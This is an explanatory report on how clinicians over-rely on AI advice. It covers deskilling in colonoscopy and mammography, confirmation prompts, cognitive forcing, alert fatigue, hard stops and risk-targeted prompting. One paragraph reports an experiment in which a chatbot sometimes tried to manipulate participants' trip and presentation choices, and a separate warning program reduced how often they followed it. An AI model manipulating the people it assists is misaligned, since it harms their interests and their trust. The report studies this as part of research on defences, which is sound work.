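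Some patients might do better without AI. A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer when working without AI, and suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, and invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps, so a difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

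A simple calculation shows how much unaided practice would have to achieve to repay its cost. Let *u* be the share of cases done without AI, *b* the number of percentage points AI adds to detection, and *g* the number of points by which unaided practice improves detection in the remaining cases. Detection rises overall only if

*g* > *ub* / (1 − *u*).

If a doctor does 10% of colonoscopies without AI and the AI adds 8 points, as in the trials, unaided practice must improve results in the other 90% by about 0.9 points to break even. If the AI adds 2.2 points, as in routine work, an improvement of about 0.2 points is enough. If half the cases are unaided, as in Poland, the improvement must match the AI's whole benefit. No study has measured this improvement, *g*. The calculation leaves out the value of having capable doctors when the AI breaks down.

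The downside of working without AI is greater in breast screening, if the Swedish trial is a good guide. Based on its figures, clinicians could find 14 fewer cancers if they read 10,000 women's mammograms without AI.

Hospitals could have doctors work without AI on low-risk patients, just as some pilots fly by hand in good weather. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older patients. Working without AI on younger patients would probably harm fewer people, but would also give doctors less practice, because most of those patients have no adenomas to find.

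Some skills may not be worth the practice needed to keep them. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Chehade says improved technology later made opening the abdomen unnecessary for many complications. Spotting polyps unaided could also become unnecessary, but a clinician who has lost that skill can no longer check the AI.

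### Stored cases instead of live patients

Clinicians can practise on old cases without putting anyone at risk. A radiologist can read last year's scans with the AI off and learn the confirmed diagnosis after each one, feedback that live work lacks. The hospital can include scans that its own AI got wrong and give every radiologist the same set. The main drawback is that this practice takes time and treats no patients.

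Stored cases also measure skill better. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor's adenoma detection rate. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. In a stored set, the hospital knows where every lesion is and can include as many as it likes.

People may still do better on such a test than in real work, because lesions are much rarer in real work. For colonoscopy, a recording also tests only part of the skill, since a doctor watching it can practise recognising polyps but can't steer the camera to look behind a fold.

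For live patients, delaying the AI's output would often be safer than switching the AI off. A radiologist could record a finding, then see the AI's output before the report goes out. The radiologist would get unaided practice and could immediately compare the two readings, and the patient would still benefit from the AI. In the Milan experiment, deciding first did not stop radiologists from switching to wrong suggestions, so this arrangement might preserve their skill without making them better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

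Delaying the AI is harder in colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to go back over the same stretch of bowel. The editorial on the Japanese study mentions a trial in which a second observer monitored the AI's output. A clinic could use a similar arrangement for practice. The doctor would search unaided while a nurse watched the AI's screen and spoke up before the camera moved on from a polyp the doctor had missed.

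## Do confirmation prompts make clinicians think, or only click?

Some confirmation prompts prevent errors in working hospitals. When prescribers had to re-enter a patient's details before placing an order, they made about 40% fewer wrong-patient orders, while a prompt that required a single click cut these errors by 16%. But both prompts concern the patient's identity, which the prescriber can check on the screen. Judging whether an AI system has reasoned correctly is much harder. Prompts have reduced over-reliance on AI in some experiments and failed in others, and few of the participants were clinicians.

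### What each prompt demands

Some confirmation prompts take more work than others, but a determined or tired clinician can get past any of them without thinking about the AI suggestion.

| Demand | What it should make the user do | How to satisfy it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A click | Notice the action and reconsider it | Click without reading |
| A forced wait | Form an opinion in the meantime | Do something else until it ends |
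| Re-entry of information | Look up a fact and compare it with the plan | Copy the fact from the screen |
| A written reason | Look for evidence | Type a stock phrase or paste the AI's explanation |
| The user's own answer first | Judge the case before the AI can influence it | Enter a guess, then switch to the AI's answer |

Suppose an AI system recommends an antibiotic and a dose for a patient with pneumonia, and a prompt asks the doctor to confirm them. A doctor who knows where the "confirm" button is can click it without reading the prompt. Forcing the doctor to wait before confirming slows them down, but they may spend the extra seconds thinking about the next patient.

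A re-entry prompt could ask for the patient's latest kidney test result, which affects the safe dose of many antibiotics. The doctor would have to find the number and type it in, and the software could check it against the record. But the doctor could still copy the number without working out what it means for the dose.

Software can't easily judge a written reason. It can check that the box contains text, but a doctor who types "pneumonia" has only repeated what the AI suggested. If doctors have to choose a drug before seeing the AI's choice, they have to attempt the problem themselves, and the hospital gets a record of their unaided answer, though they can still abandon it afterwards.

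Researchers use the term cognitive forcing function for a design that makes users think before they can accept advice. Clinicians were already familiar with the idea from checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 American adults recruited online. For each meal shown in a photograph, participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to change. It was right for about three-quarters of the meals and overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in the rest.

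The researchers tested three forcing designs. In the first, participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. In the second, they waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, in some cases with a note on the AI's confidence, and others had no AI. Each person worked with two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

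The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. On meals where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had never seen its answer.

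Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. By a rough estimate from the averages, people with forcing chose correctly on about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% without it. That drop would cancel most of the gain from rejecting bad advice, and it suggests that forcing led people to reject some good advice too.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking for the user's own answer over a 30-second wait. For a clinician who gets 50 AI suggestions a day, the waits alone would take 25 minutes.

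Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones. But they were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), and that difference could be due to chance. The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who liked and trusted a system less did better when it was wrong. This correlation does not prove that a prompt has to be unpleasant to work, because sceptical people might both dislike an AI system and catch more of its errors.

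The benefit also seemed to depend on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Among people who scored above the median, forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups became much better at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, with gains of 21 and 17 points. But only the high scorers improved significantly on the complete answer, which also required choosing the best replacement. They were also the group that liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

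Doctors may tolerate such designs better than people paid $2.50 to rearrange meals. Riva, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in high-stakes fields such as healthcare to be more willing to accept extra steps, but expects users to abandon demanding systems when decisions are routine. Much of a clinician's work is both high-stakes and routine, so we can't tell from this prediction whether hospital staff would accept the extra steps.

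### Mixed results since 2021

Later researchers have tried prompts that ask users to think about something specific. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 online participants review AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan listing the steps it would take, and a draft based on that plan. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans, for example by leaving out an essential step.

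Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions were the least likely to accept a flawed plan, and those who answered the "what if" prompt were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore based on a comparison with the "what if" prompt. Answering both prompts had no additional benefit.

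The assumptions prompt may have done better because it was more specific. A language model wrote a question for every step of each plan, with a choice of answers, while the "what if" questions came from a template. A participant who sees a doubtful assumption written out already has some help finding the error.

As published, the paper's statistical model contradicts the raw figures, which makes the result less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the model gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, whereas the raw figures give it the highest. The model also reverses the difference between plans with and without errors. The most likely explanation is that the model counted wrong answers instead of right ones.

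Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, even though they caught fewer errors with it. A hospital that chose between prompts by surveying its staff could easily pick the worse one.

The three forcing designs in the 2021 experiment required participants to click, wait or answer first. None asked them to consider why the AI might be wrong, though Ghosh and colleagues also describe the experiment as requiring this. The experiment is therefore not evidence for prompts that ask people to criticise a suggestion.

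Cognitive forcing has also failed in a task closer to medicine. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. The AI recommendations were biased, and three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias's effect, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

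Biased advice may be harder to catch than a wrong ingredient. In the meal experiment, participants could look at the photograph again and see the rice that the AI had missed. A biased estimate of someone's risk of violence can look reasonable in every case. Clinicians would not find the bias by spending more time on one patient's file, because it shows only when they compare estimates for similar patients from different groups.

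In a similar task, changing the wording of a biased AI's advice kept it from biasing people's decisions. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the system only flagged a feature of the case without recommending a response.

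Changing the wording adds no clicks or time, but it may weaken good advice, because a clinician who is free to ignore a biased flag may also ignore a correct one. The two experiments on psychiatric emergencies are too different to show that changing the wording works better than forcing, but it is easier to try.

### Checking the patient's identity

The best evidence from working hospitals concerns an error unrelated to AI, in which a doctor with several patients' records open orders a drug or a scan for the wrong one. To count these errors, Jason Adelman and colleagues developed the retract-and-reorder measure, which finds orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for another patient within the next ten (Joint Commission, 2023). The clinicians involved confirmed to the researchers that 76% of these events were errors. By this measure, prescribers at four hospitals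 placed about 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 prescribers and 901,776 ordering sessions, reported in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013). Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes the two prompts they tested. One showed the patient's name, gender and age and required a single click. The other blocked the order screen until the prescriber typed the patient's initials, gender and age. A control group had no prompt.

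The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entry reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals do not overlap, so re-entry was almost certainly more effective. Re-entry took prescribers about 6.6 seconds each time.

The trial isolates the effect of what a prompt demands better than the AI experiments do, because both prompts concerned the same fact and appeared at the same point. A prescriber can click past a name without reading it, but has to know or look up whose initials to type. The mistake becomes obvious if the initials on the screen are not those of the patient the prescriber has in mind.

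In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a forced wait in five emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a window prompted physicians to confirm the patient's identity but blocked any response for the first 2.5 seconds. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders fell 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000.

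Two years later, the rate was still 24.8% below its original level. The study was not randomised, and other changes over those two years might have contributed. The evidence for the immediate reduction is stronger, because the reduction remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients, whose doctors did not get the prompt, as a comparison. Still, most of the benefit apparently lasted through two years of daily repetition, far longer than any of the AI experiments ran.

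Physicians looked at the window for 4.2 seconds on average, so they typically dismissed it less than two seconds after they could. When they realised they had the wrong patient, they looked for 4.9 seconds. A few seconds are evidently enough to recognise the wrong name, but nobody could check a diagnosis that quickly.

The prompts added about 2.1 minutes to a shift, which works out at 30 prompts per shift. Preventing one retract-and-reorder event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or about 43 shifts' worth of prompts. If prescribers in Adelman's trial made errors at a similar rate, re-entry would have taken about as much time per error prevented, because it took longer than the prompts but stopped more errors.

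Whether the prompts are worth that burden depends on errors the measure doesn't count. It includes only mistakes that the prescriber notices and corrects within minutes, many of which would have done no harm. The prompts presumably also prevent some wrong-patient orders that nobody would have noticed in time, which are the dangerous ones, but neither study shows how many.

Displaying the patient's photograph may also reduce wrong-patient orders, without adding a step. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2.6 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's photograph at the top. The study was observational, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without. If the photographs did reduce errors, this suggests that prompts work partly by showing prescribers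 the right information, and that the extra effort is not always necessary.

### Writing a reason

The best-known trial of written justification, published by Daniella Meeker and colleagues in 2016, concerns antibiotics for illnesses they don't help, such as colds. The researchers randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different combinations of three methods, or to none, for 18 months. In one method, a clinician who ordered an unnecessary antibiotic was asked to write a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record showed that no justification had been given. A clinician who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason, and nothing was added to the record.

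The share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2% with the justification prompt. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, which had no intervention, so the prompt accounts for about 7 percentage points of the drop. In the year after the researchers switched the prompts off, prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group but kept falling in the control group. The prompt had apparently influenced clinicians while they were ordering without giving them a lasting habit.

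These clinicians probably already knew that antibiotics don't cure colds. They had to explain a questionable choice where colleagues could read the explanation, and giving up the choice was easier than defending it. But a doctor who believes a wrong AI diagnosis sees nothing to be embarrassed about and can write a sincere reason for the wrong decision.

It also matters which choice requires an explanation. In the antibiotic trial, clinicians could avoid explaining by cancelling the prescription, which was usually the right decision. If a hospital asks clinicians for a reason only when they reject an AI suggestion, accepting it becomes easier, and the prompt may increase over-reliance. If it asks only when they accept, the prompt may lead them to reject good advice. Asking in both cases would avoid favouring either choice but would take more time.

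Requiring people to write a response has not clearly helped them resist AI advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave 150 participants two tasks with a chatbot, planning a trip and researching a work presentation, during which the chatbot sometimes tried to manipulate them. With no protection, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. They followed 53.7% when a separate program warned them as the manipulation happened, and 63.0% when the same warning also required a written response.

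With about 30 people in each group, the rate with the written response did not differ significantly from either of the others. Writing brought no detectable benefit, but the experiment does not show that it weakened the warning. In the successful warning, the program had detected a suspicious message and told the user when to be careful. Hospital prompts usually lack this advantage, and a prompt that appears with every AI suggestion does not show clinicians which ones need more care.

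### From a patient's name to an AI's reasoning

A patient's identity is easy to check because there is one right answer, the prescriber already knows it, and the computer can verify what the prescriber types. An AI-written diagnosis may lack all three advantages. Several diagnoses may fit the same symptoms, the doctor might not know which is right, and the software has no confirmed diagnosis to compare with the doctor's answer.

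How much a design can help seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. They also summarise *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in which people looked for the shortest route through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Showing part of the AI's solution and leaving users to work out the rest reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better. People can check a route by adding up its parts, so in that task seeing the complete solution may have helped more than being forced to think.

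Hospitals could apply this by asking clinicians about the facts an AI suggestion depends on. For a low sepsis score, the prompt might ask the clinician to enter the patient's current breathing rate and blood pressure. This would take longer than a click, but it would catch a score based on old or missing measurements. It would be much less useful if the score was wrong despite correct measurements. The 40% figure for error reduction comes from identity checks alone, so it may not apply to this kind of prompt.

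For judgements that don't reduce to a few facts, asking for the clinician's own answer first has the best rationale, because no other prompt requires the clinician to judge the case. But in the meal experiment it did no better than making people wait, and in the Milan mammography experiment it gave radiologists little protection. A hospital could strengthen it by asking clinicians who change their answer to name the finding that changed their mind. That would add a step only when the clinician and the AI disagree, though it could discourage clinicians from accepting a correct suggestion.

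Answering before seeing the AI's output can also help when the AI misses something, because this step doesn't need a mark or an order to trigger it. In Chen's mammography experiment, it would at least have made readers search the whole image before the tool could influence them.

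## How often can a prompt appear before clinicians ignore it?

Nobody has measured the limit for prompts about AI suggestions. Evidence from other alerts suggests the limit depends at least as much on how often a prompt is useful as on how often it appears. The identity prompts in five emergency departments appeared about 30 times a shift, and most of their benefit seems to have lasted two years. But clinicians override the great majority of drug-interaction alerts, which warn that two of a patient's medicines may be harmful together.

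### Too many alerts, too few worth reading

Alert fatigue has two main causes. One is the number of alerts, since a clinician who gets more of them has less attention for each. The other is low relevance. If 19 out of 20 alerts are useless, a clinician who dismisses them all without reading will be right 95% of the time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians can then start dismissing alerts out of habit, including the true ones.

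Any new prompt competes for attention with the alerts clinicians already get. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports on a 2023 hospital trial that used alerts to recruit patients with heart failure. On days when physicians received one of the trial's alerts, they also received a median of 28 unrelated ones.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90% and found that it stayed high even where adjustments had greatly reduced the number of alerts. Reducing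 the number of alerts may not help much if most of the remaining ones are still useless.

Overriding an alert is sometimes the right decision. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible if they did.

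Override rates are therefore a poor measure of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital that introduces prompts for AI suggestions would need to record that baseline at the start and count the errors clinicians catch rather than the prompts they click through.

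Clinicians pay more attention to alerts that give them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. Presumably a clinician who knows a patient has already taken the drug safely sees little reason to stop.

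Careful selection also seems to help. A pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, included only warnings based on clear consensus about correct prescribing, and prescribers changed the order after 34.2% of alerts. Timing matters too. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and not wanting to update the patient's resuscitation status then.

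### Repeated reminders in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a vaccination was due) and 326,000 drug alerts.

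The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders but less than 1% of drug alerts. A clinician typically got about 1,000 drug alerts a year, or four or five per working day, so even that few can be too many if clinicians find them useless.

For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). About a quarter of reminders were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

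If the 30% fall applied to a single clinician as a hospital added reminders, the number accepted per visit would be proportional to

*n* × 0.7*ⁿ*,

where *n* is the number of reminders shown. This peaks at 2.8 reminders per visit, or between 2 and 5 given the uncertainty in the estimate. Beyond the peak, an extra reminder loses more responses to the others than it gains. The median clinician in the study received 3.2.

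That calculation assumes the reminders caused the difference between clinicians, which may be wrong. A clinician who dismisses a reminder may see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders could lead to more reminders and more repeats. Ancker and colleagues also could not tell which dismissals were appropriate.

A similar pattern appears with messages that don't interrupt work. Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013), in *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, sent health workers in Washington State a public health message every few months and phoned them 5 to 10 days later. The workers' odds of remembering the study's message were 41% lower for each additional message a week they had received from the local health department. The researchers did not control how many other messages people received, and people who sign up for health department emails may differ from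 those who don't.

### Getting used to a warning

People may also stop noticing an alert just because they have seen it before. Psychologists call this habituation, a weaker response to something repeated. It differs from learning that an alert is useless, because it can happen even when every alert deserves attention.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians accept new reminders less often over time. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. Many of those patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

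*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* did find a decline in responses to alerts that prompted physicians to consider a patient for a research trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 physicians received 907 alerts over 36 weeks. They responded to about half of the alerts at first and 30% to 40% by the end. Each physician received only about five alerts on average, so frequency alone seems unlikely to explain the decline. Some physicians may have lost interest in the trial or run out of suitable patients.

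The clearest experiment on habituation comes from computer security. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018) had 102 university students download and rate phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose warning listed one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. About a third of the warnings included one.

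Students saw fewer than five warnings a day. At the start they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps, but after three weeks those who always saw the same design rejected only 55%. A second group, whose warnings kept changing in colour, symbols or animation, still rejected 76%. The students may have grown bored with the task or less afraid of the apps, but this should have affected both groups. The 21-point difference is good evidence that familiarity with the warning's appearance caused part of the decline.

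In a related experiment, the same researchers put people in a brain scanner and showed them 260 warnings a day for a working week. Attention fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight. If clinicians respond the same way, a weekend off will restore only some of their attention to a prompt.

Making people use the information in a prompt may work better than changing how it looks. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, showed people a pop-up window repeatedly and then changed some of its text. Among those who saw an ordinary window, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to a third. With two designs that forced people to interact with the text, more repetition made no difference. This may help explain why typing in a patient's details prevents more errors than clicking past them. The experiment took place in a single session, so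 it doesn't establish that such prompts resist fatigue for months.

### A prompt that clinicians cannot dismiss

A hard stop is an alert that blocks an action until a set condition is met, so clinicians can't simply click past it. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues tested something close to a hard stop in a trial published in 2010. The trial involved warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin.

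The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new alert or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist intervened. The new alert blocked the order. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians could override it only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the new alerts, compared with 13.5% in the other group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, though none of the four came to harm.

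An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, a patient who needed both drugs and went without one could count as a success. The new alert appeared 194 times, and clinicians gave up 111 orders. At the other group's rate, they would have given up about 26. The alert therefore stopped about 85 additional orders and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many serious bleeds the alert prevented, which the trial was too small to measure.

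Strom described this drug combination as one of the very few interactions "that have been shown to matter". Most AI suggestions are different. If 1% are wrong, a hard stop on every suggestion would delay 99 correct ones for each error. A hard stop could still make sense for a suggestion that would be dangerous if wrong and can safely wait, such as a change to a long-term medicine. It would be a poor choice for an antibiotic in sepsis.

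### How many prompts a day?

A simple model can illustrate the trade-off for prompts that clinicians can dismiss. All its inputs are assumptions:

- A clinician sees 200 AI suggestions a day, of which 1% are wrong, so there are two errors a day.
- When prompts are very rare, a prompt adds 30 percentage points to the clinician's chance of catching an error.
- As prompts become more common, this gain shrinks by the factor exp(−5*f*), where *f* is the share of suggestions that carry a prompt.

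If the software chooses suggestions at random, the number of additional errors caught per day is

2 × *f* × 0.30 × exp(−5*f*).

Raising *f*, the share of suggestions that carry a prompt, puts prompts on more errors but makes each prompt less effective. The two effects balance at *f* = 20%.

| Suggestions with a random prompt | Prompts a day | Gain in the chance of catching a prompted error | One more error caught every | Prompts per additional error caught |
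|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 23 points | 43 working days | 430 |
| 10% | 20 | 18 points | 27 working days | 550 |
| 20% | 40 | 11 points | 23 working days | 900 |
| 50% | 100 | 2 points | 41 working days | 4,100 |
| 100% | 200 | 0.2 points | 247 working days | 49,500 |

Even at its best, random prompting achieves little. The clinician answers 40 prompts a day and catches about one more error a month. If each prompt takes 30 seconds, that is 20 minutes a day, or seven and a half hours for each extra error caught. Prompting on every suggestion catches fewer errors than prompting on one in twenty.

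The 20% figure also doesn't account for the value of the clinician's time. Going from 20 prompts a day to 40 doubles the work of answering them but catches only one more error every 129 working days. A hospital that cares about both catching errors and saving clinicians' time would choose a figure well below 20%.

The best share is one divided by the number 5 in the exponent, which sets how fast fatigue grows. It would be 50% if that number were 2 and 5% if it were 20. The 30-point gain affects the benefit but not the best share. In the 2021 meal experiment, cognitive forcing raised correct choices on bad advice by 19 points, so 30 may be generous. With a gain of 15 points, catching each additional error would take twice as many prompts.

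The New York data offer a rough check on the assumed rate of fatigue. If the 200 suggestions covered 20 patients, ten each, and every prompt per patient made clinicians 30% less responsive, the number in the exponent would be about 3.6 and the best share 28%. That is reasonably close, but accepting a vaccination reminder is a different task from catching an AI error. The model also assumes that fatigue depends only on today's prompts, whereas the students in the app experiment became less careful week by week.

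### Prompting only the riskiest suggestions

Random prompts are inefficient because 99 out of 100 land on a correct suggestion. Suppose a risk score can rank suggestions by how likely they are to be wrong, and the riskiest 5% contain half the errors. Prompting only on those means 10 prompts a day, which cover one of the two daily errors. The clinician then catches one additional error every 4.3 working days, or every 43 prompts. Random prompting takes ten times as many prompts per additional error caught at 10 prompts a day, and more than 20 times as many at the best random share.

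If even a weak score were used, with the riskiest 5% containing only 10% of the errors, each additional error caught would take about 214 prompts, half as many as with random selection. The advantage is probably larger than the model shows, because the model includes only the number of prompts. With the better score, one prompt in ten would concern a real error rather than one in a hundred, which should give clinicians more reason to keep reading the prompts.

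A test in Google's Chrome browser suggests that choosing when to interrupt people can reduce the burden. *"Shhh...be quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* tested a less intrusive prompt on more than 40 million users, with software deciding when to use it. This reduced unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30%, while the rate at which people granted permission changed by less than 5%. However, the test measured interruptions and did not require users to spot errors.

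Targeted prompts may lead clinicians to assume that a suggestion without a prompt is safe, and to check it less than they would if there were no prompts at all. In the model, one error a day falls among the 190 suggestions without a prompt. If the chance of catching that error fell by more than 23 percentage points, the loss would outweigh the prompts' gains. A fall that large is possible, since readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the tool had left unmarked fell by 32 points in Chen's mammography experiment.

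### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

The best evidence for directing clinicians' attention is the 2026 trial by Qazi's group in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. When they opened a recommendation, half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for that case, with a red, orange or green light.

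Three language models produced the confidence ratings, and the software averaged them. According to the trial's registry entry, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above this but below 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%. Green ratings still came with a standard safety warning.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The cues required no click or written answer, so directing physicians' attention may help without adding a step.

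The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show whether the general accuracy figure contributed anything. This matters for fatigue because the accuracy figure is the same for every case and clinicians would soon stop noticing it, whereas the light changes with the recommendation.

The trial also cannot show how well either cue would work over time. Each physician saw six cases in a session of about 75 minutes, and half the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. At the trial's error rate, nine out of ten red lights would flag a wrong recommendation. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, about one in twelve red lights would do so, and physicians could learn to ignore them much as they ignore drug alerts.

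Planted errors may also be easier for the rating models to detect than an AI system's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so the three models were not particularly likely to share them. In real use, language models trained on similar material may all rely on the same outdated guideline, and a wrong recommendation would then get a green light.

### Why keep a few random prompts?

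A risk score can direct clinicians only to the kinds of error it detects. Under the model's assumptions, half the errors are of other kinds, and prompts based only on the score would never flag them. A few random prompts would flag some of these errors and remind clinicians that an unmarked suggestion can be wrong.

Random prompts catch too few errors to be worth adding for that reason alone. Adding two a day to the ten targeted prompts would reduce the number of additional errors caught per clinician per year from about 51 to 49, because the extra prompts make the others slightly less effective. But catching two fewer errors a year is acceptable if the random prompts provide information that the hospital can't get otherwise.

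Random prompts can show whether the risk score still works. A department of 50 clinicians would answer about 22,000 of them a year on suggestions the score had rated as safe. If independent reviewers checked 2,000 of those suggestions, they should find 10 or 11 errors. Finding 30 would strongly suggest that the score was missing more errors than expected, perhaps because an update to the AI system had changed the mistakes it makes.

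Random prompts also measure attention more fairly than targeted ones. When clinicians start spending less time on targeted prompts, the score may have begun to flag easier cases. Random selection removes most of that ambiguity, so a steady fall in the time spent, or in the share of facts re-entered correctly, would be an early sign of fatigue. Both measures still only track activity, and some of the Berlin students missed the error even though they opened every reading they needed.

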